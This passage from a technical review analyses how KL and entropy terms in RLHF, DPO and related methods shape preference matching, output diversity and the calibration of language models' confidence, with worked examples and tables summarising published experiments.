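| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |

The paper's headline improvements are in the first and last rows, which use different values of β. The experiments divide the reward by β, both in training and in the target, so the two rows have different targets. At β = 0.1, the target for a 70% preference is 99.98%, so the drop to 0.68 doesn't mean that the policy came closer to the preference shares people expressed. Xiao and colleagues defend the rescaling as a way to correct an imperfect reward model, but only the rows for β = 1 test whether the policy matches the reward model as trained.

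Even in those rows the remaining mismatch is large. A policy that was certain to choose a response to which the reward model gave only 21% would have a divergence of 1.57. The method also had side effects. In the Llama run with that divergence, the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, probably in part because each additional token can add to the bonus, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Surprisingly, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrated on text above the cut-off. They did not have people judge the responses, and they concede that their criterion for natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

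### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference but lets developers set its pull separately. It maximises

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

With α = β this is ordinary RLHF. Otherwise, the terms combine into the average of r + β log π_ref − α log π, and the derivation used for RLHF gives the optimal policy

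π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α) / Z

For two responses, the policy's log-odds are β/α times the reference's log-odds plus 1/α times the log-odds of people's preference. Solving the same formula for the reward gives a loss in the style of DPO, which needs no separate reward model:

−log σ( α log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − β log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

The table applies the formula to the prompt on which 70% of people prefer A.

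| Entropy weight α | Weight on the reference β | A's choice share, reference at 50% | A's choice share, reference at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 70% | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99.98% | 99.98% |

The entropy weight matters most here. Removing the reference at α = 0.1 leaves A at 99.98%, while raising α to 1 lowers it to 65% or 70%, even though the reference still has a weight of 0.1. An entropy bonus therefore helps with matching only if it is large, and Slocum and colleagues note that the bonuses common in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than theirs. The fitted preference probability is still 70% in every row when computed from α log π − β log π_ref.

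According to Slocum and colleagues, α = 1 recovers proportional representation, meaning that choice shares equal people's preferences. This also requires β = 0 or an even reference. Otherwise the shares differ from the preferences, by only five percentage points in the example, but the gap can be much wider for long texts. If the reference favours one string over another by a factor of e^50, it still multiplies the odds between them by e^5, or about 148, at α = 1 and β = 0.1.

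The same exponent weakens the reference's protection against bad text. If a garbled response is e^40 times less likely than a sensible one under the reference, the reference term now makes it only e^4 (about 55) times less likely. Garbled strings are so numerous that the exact optimum at these weights would probably produce mostly gibberish, as in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. Training with the DPO-style loss may avoid this because it starts from a fluent model and only compares responses in the dataset, few of which are garbled. If so, the trained model stays fluent only because training stops short of the optimum.

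With the KL term split, a policy that starts as a copy of the reference no longer gives every pair a fitted preference of 50%. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and the 10% reference, the initial estimate is that 12% of people prefer A. For long texts, the initial estimates can be close to 0 or 1, and correcting them requires large changes to the model.

### Temperature applied to whole responses

Users can already make a model's output more varied by raising the sampling temperature t. At each step, this raises the token probabilities to the power 1/t and rescales them to sum to 1. Soft Preference Learning's optimum is the DPO policy raised to the power β/α and rescaled over whole responses, so Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature.

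The two kinds of temperature differ when some openings allow more continuations than others. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Coffee" or "Tea" equally often. After "Coffee", one ending has a probability of 60% and a hundred rare endings share the other 40%. After "Tea", two endings have 50% each. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become:

| | Original | Token-level temperature | Global temperature |
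|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" with its main ending | 30% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| "Tea" with either ending, each | 25% | 25% | 8.3% |
| "Coffee" with any of the rare endings | 20% | 45% | 74% |

Token-level temperature makes the most likely response much less likely than the runners-up. Global temperature preserves the ranking of individual responses, which Slocum and colleagues count as an important advantage. But it gives the rare endings as a group even more probability than token-level temperature does. If those endings were nonsense, global temperature would produce more of it. The preserved ranking therefore cannot explain by itself why Slocum and colleagues' trained models stayed coherent. It seems more likely that they did so because training stops short of the optimum.

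### Diversity and repeated attempts

The trained models stayed more coherent. For their main test of diversity, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogue data with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity by distance between text embeddings, logical disagreement and variety of content, with a language model judging the last two. They compared each measure with win rate on a chat benchmark, the score from a separate reward model and cross-entropy to the reference, which they used as measures of quality.

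Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with token-level temperature in all nine comparisons. In six, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. Cross-entropy to the reference is a weak measure of quality, since a model that learned nothing from the preferences could do well on it, but the difference was also clear in the generated text. Asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept using the same name for the doctor. At a token temperature of 1.4, it produced many non-words, whereas Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2 gained variety with far fewer such errors. Its quality also eventually fell at high global temperatures.

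The result was similar for political opinions. Each model gave 32 responses to each of 60 statements, and a language model rated how strongly each response agreed. Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2 produced about as wide a spread of opinions as DPO at a token temperature of 1.4, and a wider spread than ordinary DPO. This is evidence of more variety, but the test did not compare the spread with any population's opinions.

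Variety can also help when a model has many attempts at a problem and a checker can recognise a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and had it attempt 400 problems 128 times each. Half the problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and half from MATH, a harder set. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

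| Problems | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

Extra variety helped on hard problems and hurt on medium ones. With 128 attempts, raising the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success from 47% to 72%. If the model solves a problem one time in four, at least one of the 128 attempts is already almost certain to succeed, so there is almost no room to improve. With DPO, 30–40% of the 128 solutions repeated earlier ones, so those attempts were wasted.

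The evidence for an advantage over token-level temperature is weaker. The better global temperature was 1.1 on one problem set and 1.2 on the other, and the gains over a token temperature of 1.1 were 4.3 and 1.3 percentage points on small samples. When Slocum and colleagues also removed improbable tokens during sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

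None of this is evidence for preference matching. A global temperature of 1.2 at β = 0.1 gives α = 0.12, and A's share in the two-answer example is still above 99% at that value. Slocum and colleagues found the best results with α between β, the standard setting, and 1, the preference-matching value.

### H-DPO and the case for less entropy

In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) split the KL term in the same way but mostly lower the entropy weight. Their method, H-DPO, has the same loss as Soft Preference Learning. Its main parameter, which they also call α, is the ratio of the entropy weight to β, so it equals the global temperature.

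Omura and colleagues favour ratios below 1 because of a curve-fitting experiment. When they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks by minimising the KL divergence, the curve spread across both peaks and the valley between them. At a ratio of 0.6, it settled on one peak. A language model that covered the valleys of its reference would generate text to which the reference assigns low probability, so they expect a sharper policy to perform better.

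The experiments used Mistral models trained on UltraFeedback, with three random seeds per setting. The scores below are for school mathematics, coding, multiple-choice questions and instruction following.

| Entropy weight ÷ β | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
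| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

A slightly lower ratio improved every score, though the gain on GSM8K was about as large as the variation between seeds. A sharper policy also tolerated higher sampling temperatures. With temperature adjusted, models with a lower ratio gave more varied output at the same MMLU-Pro score.

On repeated attempts at GSM8K, Omura and colleagues generally found lower ratios better, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that a higher one helped on hard problems. The higher ratio also hurt on easy and medium problems, which an overall score includes, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Omura and colleagues also found that a ratio of 1.1 did better on the coding test beyond 100 attempts, and they recommend higher ratios for tasks that need diversity. The best entropy weight for performance depends on the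 task and the number of attempts, and there is no reason to expect it to equal the weight that matches human preferences.

### Changing the reward instead

Developers can also keep the ordinary KL term and change the rewards. At the KL optimum, two responses are equally likely if the one that is rarer under the reference has a reward higher by β log r, where r is the ratio of the more common response's reference probability to the rarer one's. If the reference produces two correct proofs in a ratio of 9 to 1, the rarer proof needs a bonus of only 0.22 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues add such bonuses to good responses that are rare under the reference, setting each bonus relative to a more common good response. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

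Splitting the KL term has a weaker effect on the same proofs. A global temperature of 2 reduces the ratio from 9:1 to 3:1, and only removing the reference makes it even. GX-Chen and colleagues say that entropy regularisation with a low weight also turns small reward differences into very large differences in probability. Their own target is uniform coverage of good responses, which suits proofs but differs from preference matching. If both drinks counted as good, a model that met this target would recommend coffee half the time even if 70% of people preferred it.

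*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. The paper derives another target from this, in which probabilities are proportional to rewards. A KL term is then not needed to prevent collapse, and its effect is to move the policy from these proportions towards the reference. If the rewards were e^r, with r from a Bradley-Terry reward model, this target would be the same as preference matching. A would have a reward of 2.33 and B a reward of 1, so A would have a probability of 70%.

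### Whether a policy should match preferences

A matching policy copies labellers' mistakes as well as their tastes, so the case for matching depends on how much of their disagreement is error. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between labellers for the dialogue data they used, and accept an earlier judgement that much of this disagreement is random noise. They offer this noise as a possible reason quality fell at high values of α.

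The disagreement rate alone cannot show how much of the disagreement is noise. Two raters would disagree on 37% of pairs if all raters had the same tastes but made mistakes on 24.5% of labels, or if nobody made mistakes and people split 75.5% to 24.5% on every pair. Asking the same raters again would help separate mistakes from differences in taste, because raters would repeat answers that reflect stable tastes but usually not random mistakes.

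Noise justifies some sharpening, but less than standard training applies. Let s be the share of people who really prefer A and ε the probability that a label is wrong. The share of labels that favour A is then

q = s(1 − ε) + (1 − s)ε

and solving for s gives (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If 70% of labels favour A, the correction is:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Share of people who prefer A | Entropy weight α that gives this share without a reference |
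|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 1 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 100% | approaches 0 |

At α = 0.1 the policy gives A 99.98% of the time, which is the right correction only if nearly every label for B was a mistake. The ideal α also varies with the preference, so a single setting can only approximate the correction. It would be more precise to estimate the error rate, correct the reward model and leave α at 1.

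Even when every label is right, a model that matches the distribution of people's preferences can give fewer people the answer they prefer than one that always gives the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee, 30% prefer tea, and the model knows nothing about who is asking. If it always recommends coffee, 70% of people get the answer they prefer. If it recommends coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time, 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, do. The majority's answer is therefore the better choice for a single user who wants the best guess.

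Xiao and colleagues defend matching with the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain's decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But a single answer from a matching policy gives the chain almost no information about the split. The chain would have to ask many times and count the answers, whereas a fitted preference probability, if calibrated, gives the split directly. The example is therefore a good argument for calibrated estimates of preference, but a weaker one for random answers in the same proportions.

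The case for variety is stronger when a model's outputs accumulate. Slocum and colleagues worry that a model consulted by many people could reinforce dominant political views. They also consider a writer with no strong preference between two synonyms. The KL optimum can turn a slight preference for one into near-constant use. They cite research that found words common in ChatGPT's output became far more frequent in academic papers. Matching is a sensible aim in this case because using both synonyms keeps the language varied without making the text worse for an individual reader.

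Even where matching is desirable, preference matching RLHF and Soft Preference Learning match preferences over exact strings, not meanings. Suppose a model can recommend coffee in one way and tea in ten equally good ways, and 70% of people prefer the coffee response to any of the tea responses. A policy that matches the preference for every pair makes the coffee response 2.33 times as likely as each tea response, so it recommends coffee only 19% of the time. To reproduce the 70% preference for coffee, training would have to group responses by meaning before comparing their shares, which neither method does.

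## How the KL term affects confidence in factual answers

Splitting the KL term can make a policy choose responses in proportions closer to people's preferences. Confidence in factual answers should instead match how often those answers are correct, which preference labels do not record. Changing the weight on the KL term or on entropy makes a model more or less confident, but no weight guarantees that its confidence matches its accuracy.

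### Why preference labels do not calibrate answers

Suppose a reference model faces many questions with two possible answers. It gives its favourite answer a probability of 60%, and the favourite is correct 60% of the time. Labellers do not know the correct answers, but 70% of them prefer the model's favourite because it sounds more plausible. At the optimum, preference training leaves the favourite in place, so accuracy stays at 60% and only the confidence changes:

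| Training objective | Confidence in the favourite | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 60% | 0 |
| KL term, β = 1 | 78% | 0.18 |
| KL term, β = 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.40 |
| Entropy weight α = 1, no reference | 70% | 0.10 |

An entropy weight of 1 makes the policy match the labellers, who are wrong about the odds. With β = 0.1, raising the weight to α = 2.19 brings confidence back to 60%. But on questions where the reference is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, the required weight is 0.71. No single weight works for both groups of questions, and a developer would need an answer key to find either value.

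Sharpening harms calibration when preferences raise confidence without raising accuracy. Accuracy rises with confidence when labellers can recognise the truth. If 90% of them prefer the correct answer on every question, a policy trained with β = 0.1 is nearly always right and nearly certain, so it is well calibrated.

The usual calibration tests use multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, whereas most preference data consist of longer responses to open requests. The formula for the optimal policy describes only prompts that the training covers, so the effect of training on the letter probabilities depends on how the model generalises and has to be measured.

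### Measurements before and after training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had made GPT-4 less well calibrated than its pretrained version. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) credit OpenAI with first observing this problem and call the problem universal. That claim is too strong, because they chose their four test models partly for their poor calibration and passed over Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent.

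*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) isolates the preference stage better. It compares the pretrained Mistral-7B with a version given supervised fine-tuning and a version given supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the loss functions, since pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise a proper score and DPO does not. More exactly, DPO's loss is proper for preference probabilities, which this test does not measure.

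*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a broader set of measurements from six pairs of open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each pair consists of a pretrained model and the version its developers tuned for conversation. The tuned models received the questions in their usual chat format. The ECE and Brier scores below cover the probabilities of all four options.

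| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned | Brier, pretrained | Brier, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
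| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its pretrained counterpart but had a worse Brier score, so its probabilities were worse overall. Training caused most of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE). The tuned models' average ECE was 0.19 without the chat format and 0.22 with it, compared with 0.06 for the pretrained models.

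Post-training increases expected calibration error (ECE) by amounts ranging from 5 points for the larger Llama model to 36 points for the smaller Gemma model. Because post-training combines supervised, preference and reinforcement stages, these comparisons don't show how much of the increase is due to the KL term.

### Raising the entropy weight

Slocum and colleagues tested the entropy weight more directly. They took a Mistral-7B model that had supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and trained it on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1 and several global temperatures (α/β, which is 1 for ordinary DPO). They then tested each model on questions from MMLU and from TruthfulQA, which covers topics where misconceptions are common. They prompted the model to begin its response with the letter of its chosen answer, and rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 1.

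DPO made the model less calibrated. Raising the global temperature lowered the calibration error, and the models soon became better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy close to DPO's. At temperatures slightly above 1, accuracy was a little higher than DPO's. The pattern held on both sets of questions.

The result supports the view that too little entropy contributes to overconfidence, but it does not show that developers must change the training. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image classifiers, takes much less compute. The developer leaves the model unchanged and chooses the temperature that best fits questions with known answers. In the example above, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the favourite answer log-odds of 8.88, and dividing them by a temperature of 21.9 restores the correct confidence of 60%. Training with α = 2.19 has the same effect, since 2.19/0.1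 is also 21.9.

When the whole response is a single letter, global temperature and token-level temperature rescale the same probabilities, so Soft Preference Learning is exactly DPO with temperature scaling at the optimum, though real training can depart from this. Temperature scaling never changes which letter is most likely, so the small gains in accuracy must have another cause, possibly chance differences between training runs.

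Slocum and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled DPO model in this test, and they accept that token-level temperature works well for multiple-choice answers.

Temperature scaling, a correction applied after training, cut ECE by between 42% and 60% on the four models that Xiao and colleagues tested, using questions similar to those used to fit it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a correction that needs no answer key, because it uses a pretrained model's confidence as a guide. On medical exam questions, it reduced the ECE of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. It also reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. There is therefore no evidence that Soft Preference Learning calibrates multiple-choice answers better than a correction after training. Soft Preference Learning also requires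 a training run for every temperature tried.

### Replacing the KL divergence

Wang and colleagues' method, f-DPO, replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with another f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses sampled from the reference model, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL divergence.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. The quantity r(y) − β f′(u) must therefore be the same for every response, which gives

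r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses, so training can proceed as in DPO, with β f′(u) as the implicit reward. The result requires that f′ have no finite value at u = 0, which stops the optimal policy from giving any response a probability of exactly zero. Both directions of the KL divergence meet this condition, as does χPO's combination of χ² and KL, but the χ² divergence alone does not.

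The next table applies the formula to the prompt on which 70% of people prefer A, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability. The implicit rewards are in units of β, shifted so that a response whose probability is unchanged has a reward of zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions are from their average. The α-divergences interpolate between the two directions of the KL divergence, and their parameter is unrelated to the entropy weight.

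| Divergence | Implicit reward | Response ten times likelier | Response ten times less likely | A's choice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, policy first (DPO) | log u | 2.30 | −2.30 | 99.98% |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.60 | −1.70 | 99.99% |
| α-divergence, parameter 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 1.37 | −4.32 | 98.0% |
| KL, reference first | 1 − 1/u | 0.90 | −9.00 | 94.4% |

The fitted preference probability is 70% in every row. When the reference comes first in the KL divergence, a modest drop in B's probability produces a large reward gap, so the policy can fit the preference without nearly eliminating B. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not prevent B from being nearly eliminated in this way.

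Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. The entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, was 12.25 with the usual KL divergence, 12.31 with Jensen-Shannon, 12.90 with the α-divergence at 0.5, and 13.01 with the KL divergence that takes the reference model as its first argument. Accuracy on the preference pairs fell in the same order, from 67.2% to 66.8%, 61.7% and 54.3%. Since guessing would score 50%, the most varied model had learned little about what people prefer, and part of its extra variety may reflect weaker training.

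### What closeness to the reference guarantees

Wang and colleagues also connect the penalty to answer confidence. They give a bound on the difference in ECE between two policies, which for the KL divergence is

ECE(π) − ECE(π_ref) ≤ average over prompts of 2√(2 · KL(π‖π_ref))

If the reference is well calibrated and the policy stays close to it, the policy should be well calibrated too, but the bound on the rise in ECE is loose. It allows a rise of 0.20 at a KL divergence of 0.005 and a rise of 1, the largest ECE possible, at 0.125, so it gives no information beyond that point. Guaranteeing a rise of at most 0.05 would require keeping the divergence to about 0.0003. If training raises the 60% confidence in the example to 65% without changing accuracy, the divergence is 0.005 and ECE actually rises by 0.05, a quarter of what the bound allows. At β = 0.1, the divergence in the example is 0.51,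 which is too large for the bound to limit the rise.

Exchanging the two policies in the formula shows that the bound also limits how much training can improve ECE, so a policy very close to an overconfident reference stays overconfident. Improving on the starting model's calibration, as Slocum and colleagues observed at higher temperatures, requires moving away from that model.

Taken literally, the bound can fail even at small divergences. Suppose A is the correct answer to half of a set of questions and B is correct for the other half. A reference that gives each answer 50% on every question has an ECE of zero. A policy that gives the correct answer 51% every time has a KL divergence of only 0.0002 from the reference, so the bound allows ECE to rise by at most 0.04. But the answers it samples with 51% confidence are always right and those with 49% confidence are always wrong, so its exact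 ECE is 0.49. Wide bins would hide this error by averaging the two groups, although the common choice of ten equal bins has an edge at 0.5 and would separate them. A bound of this size does hold for the gap between overall average confidence and overall accuracy.

In the accompanying experiment, Wang and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on Anthropic's preference pairs by comparing the normalised probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts with the labels. ECE rose during training, but rose less when β was larger. This is consistent with the KL term slowing the drift of those probabilities towards 0 and 1. The experiment did not test factual answers, so it does not show whether the same models became overconfident about facts.

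### Reward models that favour confident wording

Overconfidence can also come from the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the confidence that models state in words, on a scale from 0 to 10, which can differ from the probability a model gives to its answer. They compared two models before and after preference training, one with PPO and one with DPO, on a set of common-sense questions. The models gave a range of scores before the training and mostly high scores after it.

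To test whether reward models favour confident responses, researchers added confidence scores to responses in RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Each response received a random high score (7 to 10) or a random low score (0 to 3). When two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. When a good response had a low score and a bad response had a high one, the models chose the bad response much more often than in the original test. The implicit reward of a DPO model showed the same bias.

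When a reward model favours confident wording, the KL weight β determines how much of that bias reaches the policy. Suppose confident wording receives a reward bonus of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of such wording by e², or about 7.4. At β = 1, it multiplies them by only about 1.2.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. PPO-C keeps the reward model and changes the reward to

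r + 2(r − r̄)(s − ½)

where r is the reward of the response without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 for stating 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8.

In tests on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with six question sets, ordinary PPO worsened calibration compared with the supervised models, while accuracy generally improved. Both corrections consistently lowered ECE at similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Adding requests for a confidence score to ordinary PPO training worked less well, which supports the explanation that the reward was at fault.

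Neither correction uses an answer key, so the model learns to state high confidence when the reward model scores a response highly. PPO-C's reward is also linear in the stated confidence s, like the improper scoring rule that rewards exaggeration. The reward is therefore highest at 100% for any response the model predicts will score above average, and at 0% for any it predicts will score below. The measured improvement is real, but fully optimising PPO-C's objective would not produce graded confidence.

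Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another bias, which depends on who appears to have given the answer. They asked tuned models whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". It was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, and ECE was 9.8 points higher. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining.

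### Preference collapse and its repair

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence on multiple-choice questions to preference collapse. They argue that once a model has learned to put almost all its probability on one of two responses, it also puts almost all of it on one of the options A to D, whether or not that option is correct.

Their fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the finished model on questions with known answers, using −log of the probability of the correct letter as the loss. They trained on 3,000 questions from three datasets, then tested on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and 2,000 science questions from ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training. Three of their models had been trained with DPO, and they describe the fourth, Vicuna, as trained with RLHF. The table gives the ECE of each model's top answer.

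| Model | Similar questions: original | Temperature scaling | CFT | New dataset: original | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

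CFT did best on similar questions, and accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. On the new dataset, CFT was clearly better for two models, while temperature scaling was slightly better for the others. But when ECE covered the probabilities of all four options, temperature scaling beat CFT on similar questions for every model, for instance by 0.036 to 0.080 on Olmo 2. CFT did little harm to general quality, as scores on a chat benchmark stayed within 1.3 points of the originals.

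CFT works because the logarithmic score is strictly proper and the labels now record which answer is correct. The loss is therefore lowest when confidence equals the true frequency of correct answers. This would correct overconfidence from any source, so CFT's success is not evidence that preference collapse was the cause.

A stronger version of the method also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty on ECE. It raised Llama's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but left an ECE of 0.090. Removing the ECE penalty raised accuracy to 90% but made calibration poor. Training on the ECE penalty alone brought ECE close to zero, but only by reducing the model to random guessing, with 25% accuracy. The researchers explain the trade-off by a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero, but they cannot compute it for a real model.

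### Three kinds of training on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, for 1,600 steps with each method. GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DPO used β = 0.05, with the correct label as the preferred response and a random wrong label as the rejected one. In mathematics and trivia, the rejected response was an empty string instead.

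For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label among the permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, the model judged its own answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The researchers also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

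| Model | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence. Their figures support this only for DPO's AUROC, since average ECE fell under all three methods. They attribute the fall under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, and the detailed results support this explanation. On yes-or-no reading questions, both models gave nearly all their answers with close to 100% confidence, so their ECE roughly equalled their error rate. It therefore fell as they made fewer errors, even though they were no better at expressing doubt.

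Sharpening also produced underconfidence. When the DPO model judged its own trivia answers, one group had an average confidence near zero although 27% were correct, and another had a confidence of 100% although only 62% were correct. Temperature scaling can make these confidences less extreme, but on a Yes/No judgement it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot restore the model's lost ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

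The difference matters when a system acts on a model's confidence. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. For the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model achieved 95% of the possible accuracy gain while looking up 58% of the questions.

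Unlike ordinary preference data, these training labels record correctness, which makes the effect of the KL weights easier to isolate. Suppose that A is correct on 60% of a set of questions and B on the other 40%, and nothing in the questions indicates which is correct. Supervised fine-tuning minimises its loss when the model gives A a probability of 60%. In DPO's pairs, A is preferred to B 60% of the time. With β = 0.05 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy raises those odds to the 20th power and gives A 99.97%. GRPO's optimal policy with a KL coefficient of 0.001 gives A at least 99.7%. All three methods receive the same information about correctness, but the small KL weights in DPO and GRPO make the model nearly certain of an answer that is correct only 60% of the time.

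With these labels, an entropy weight of 1 and no pull towards the reference would in theory give A a probability of exactly 60%, because matching the preferences now means matching the frequency of correct answers. Xie and colleagues used only one β for DPO and one KL coefficient for GRPO, so their experiment does not test this prediction.

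## How reference-free losses work and what they do to preference probabilities

Removing the reference model from DPO leaves a loss that rewards entropy and does not keep the policy close to any earlier model. CPO, ORPO and SimPO all build on this loss. In theory, it still produces calibrated preference probabilities, but the terms these methods add can make those probabilities miscalibrated.

### DPO with the reference deleted

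Without the reference, the loss for one labelled pair is

−log σ( α log π(y⁺) − α log π(y⁻) )

Papers on reference-free methods call the weight β, but α is a better symbol because the weight applies to entropy and no KL term remains. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf et al., 2024) derives the reference-free loss from DPO's by using a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms in DPO's loss then cancel, so training no longer needs the memory or time to run a second model.

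Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the shortened loss corresponds to maximising average reward plus α times the policy's entropy. The proof follows the derivation of DPO. With the entropy written out, the objective is

Σ π(y) ( r(y) − α log π(y) ) = −α · KL(π‖π*) + α log Z, with π*(y) = e^(r(y)/α) / Z

so π* is the only policy that maximises it. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = α log π*(y) + α log Z. The last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses:

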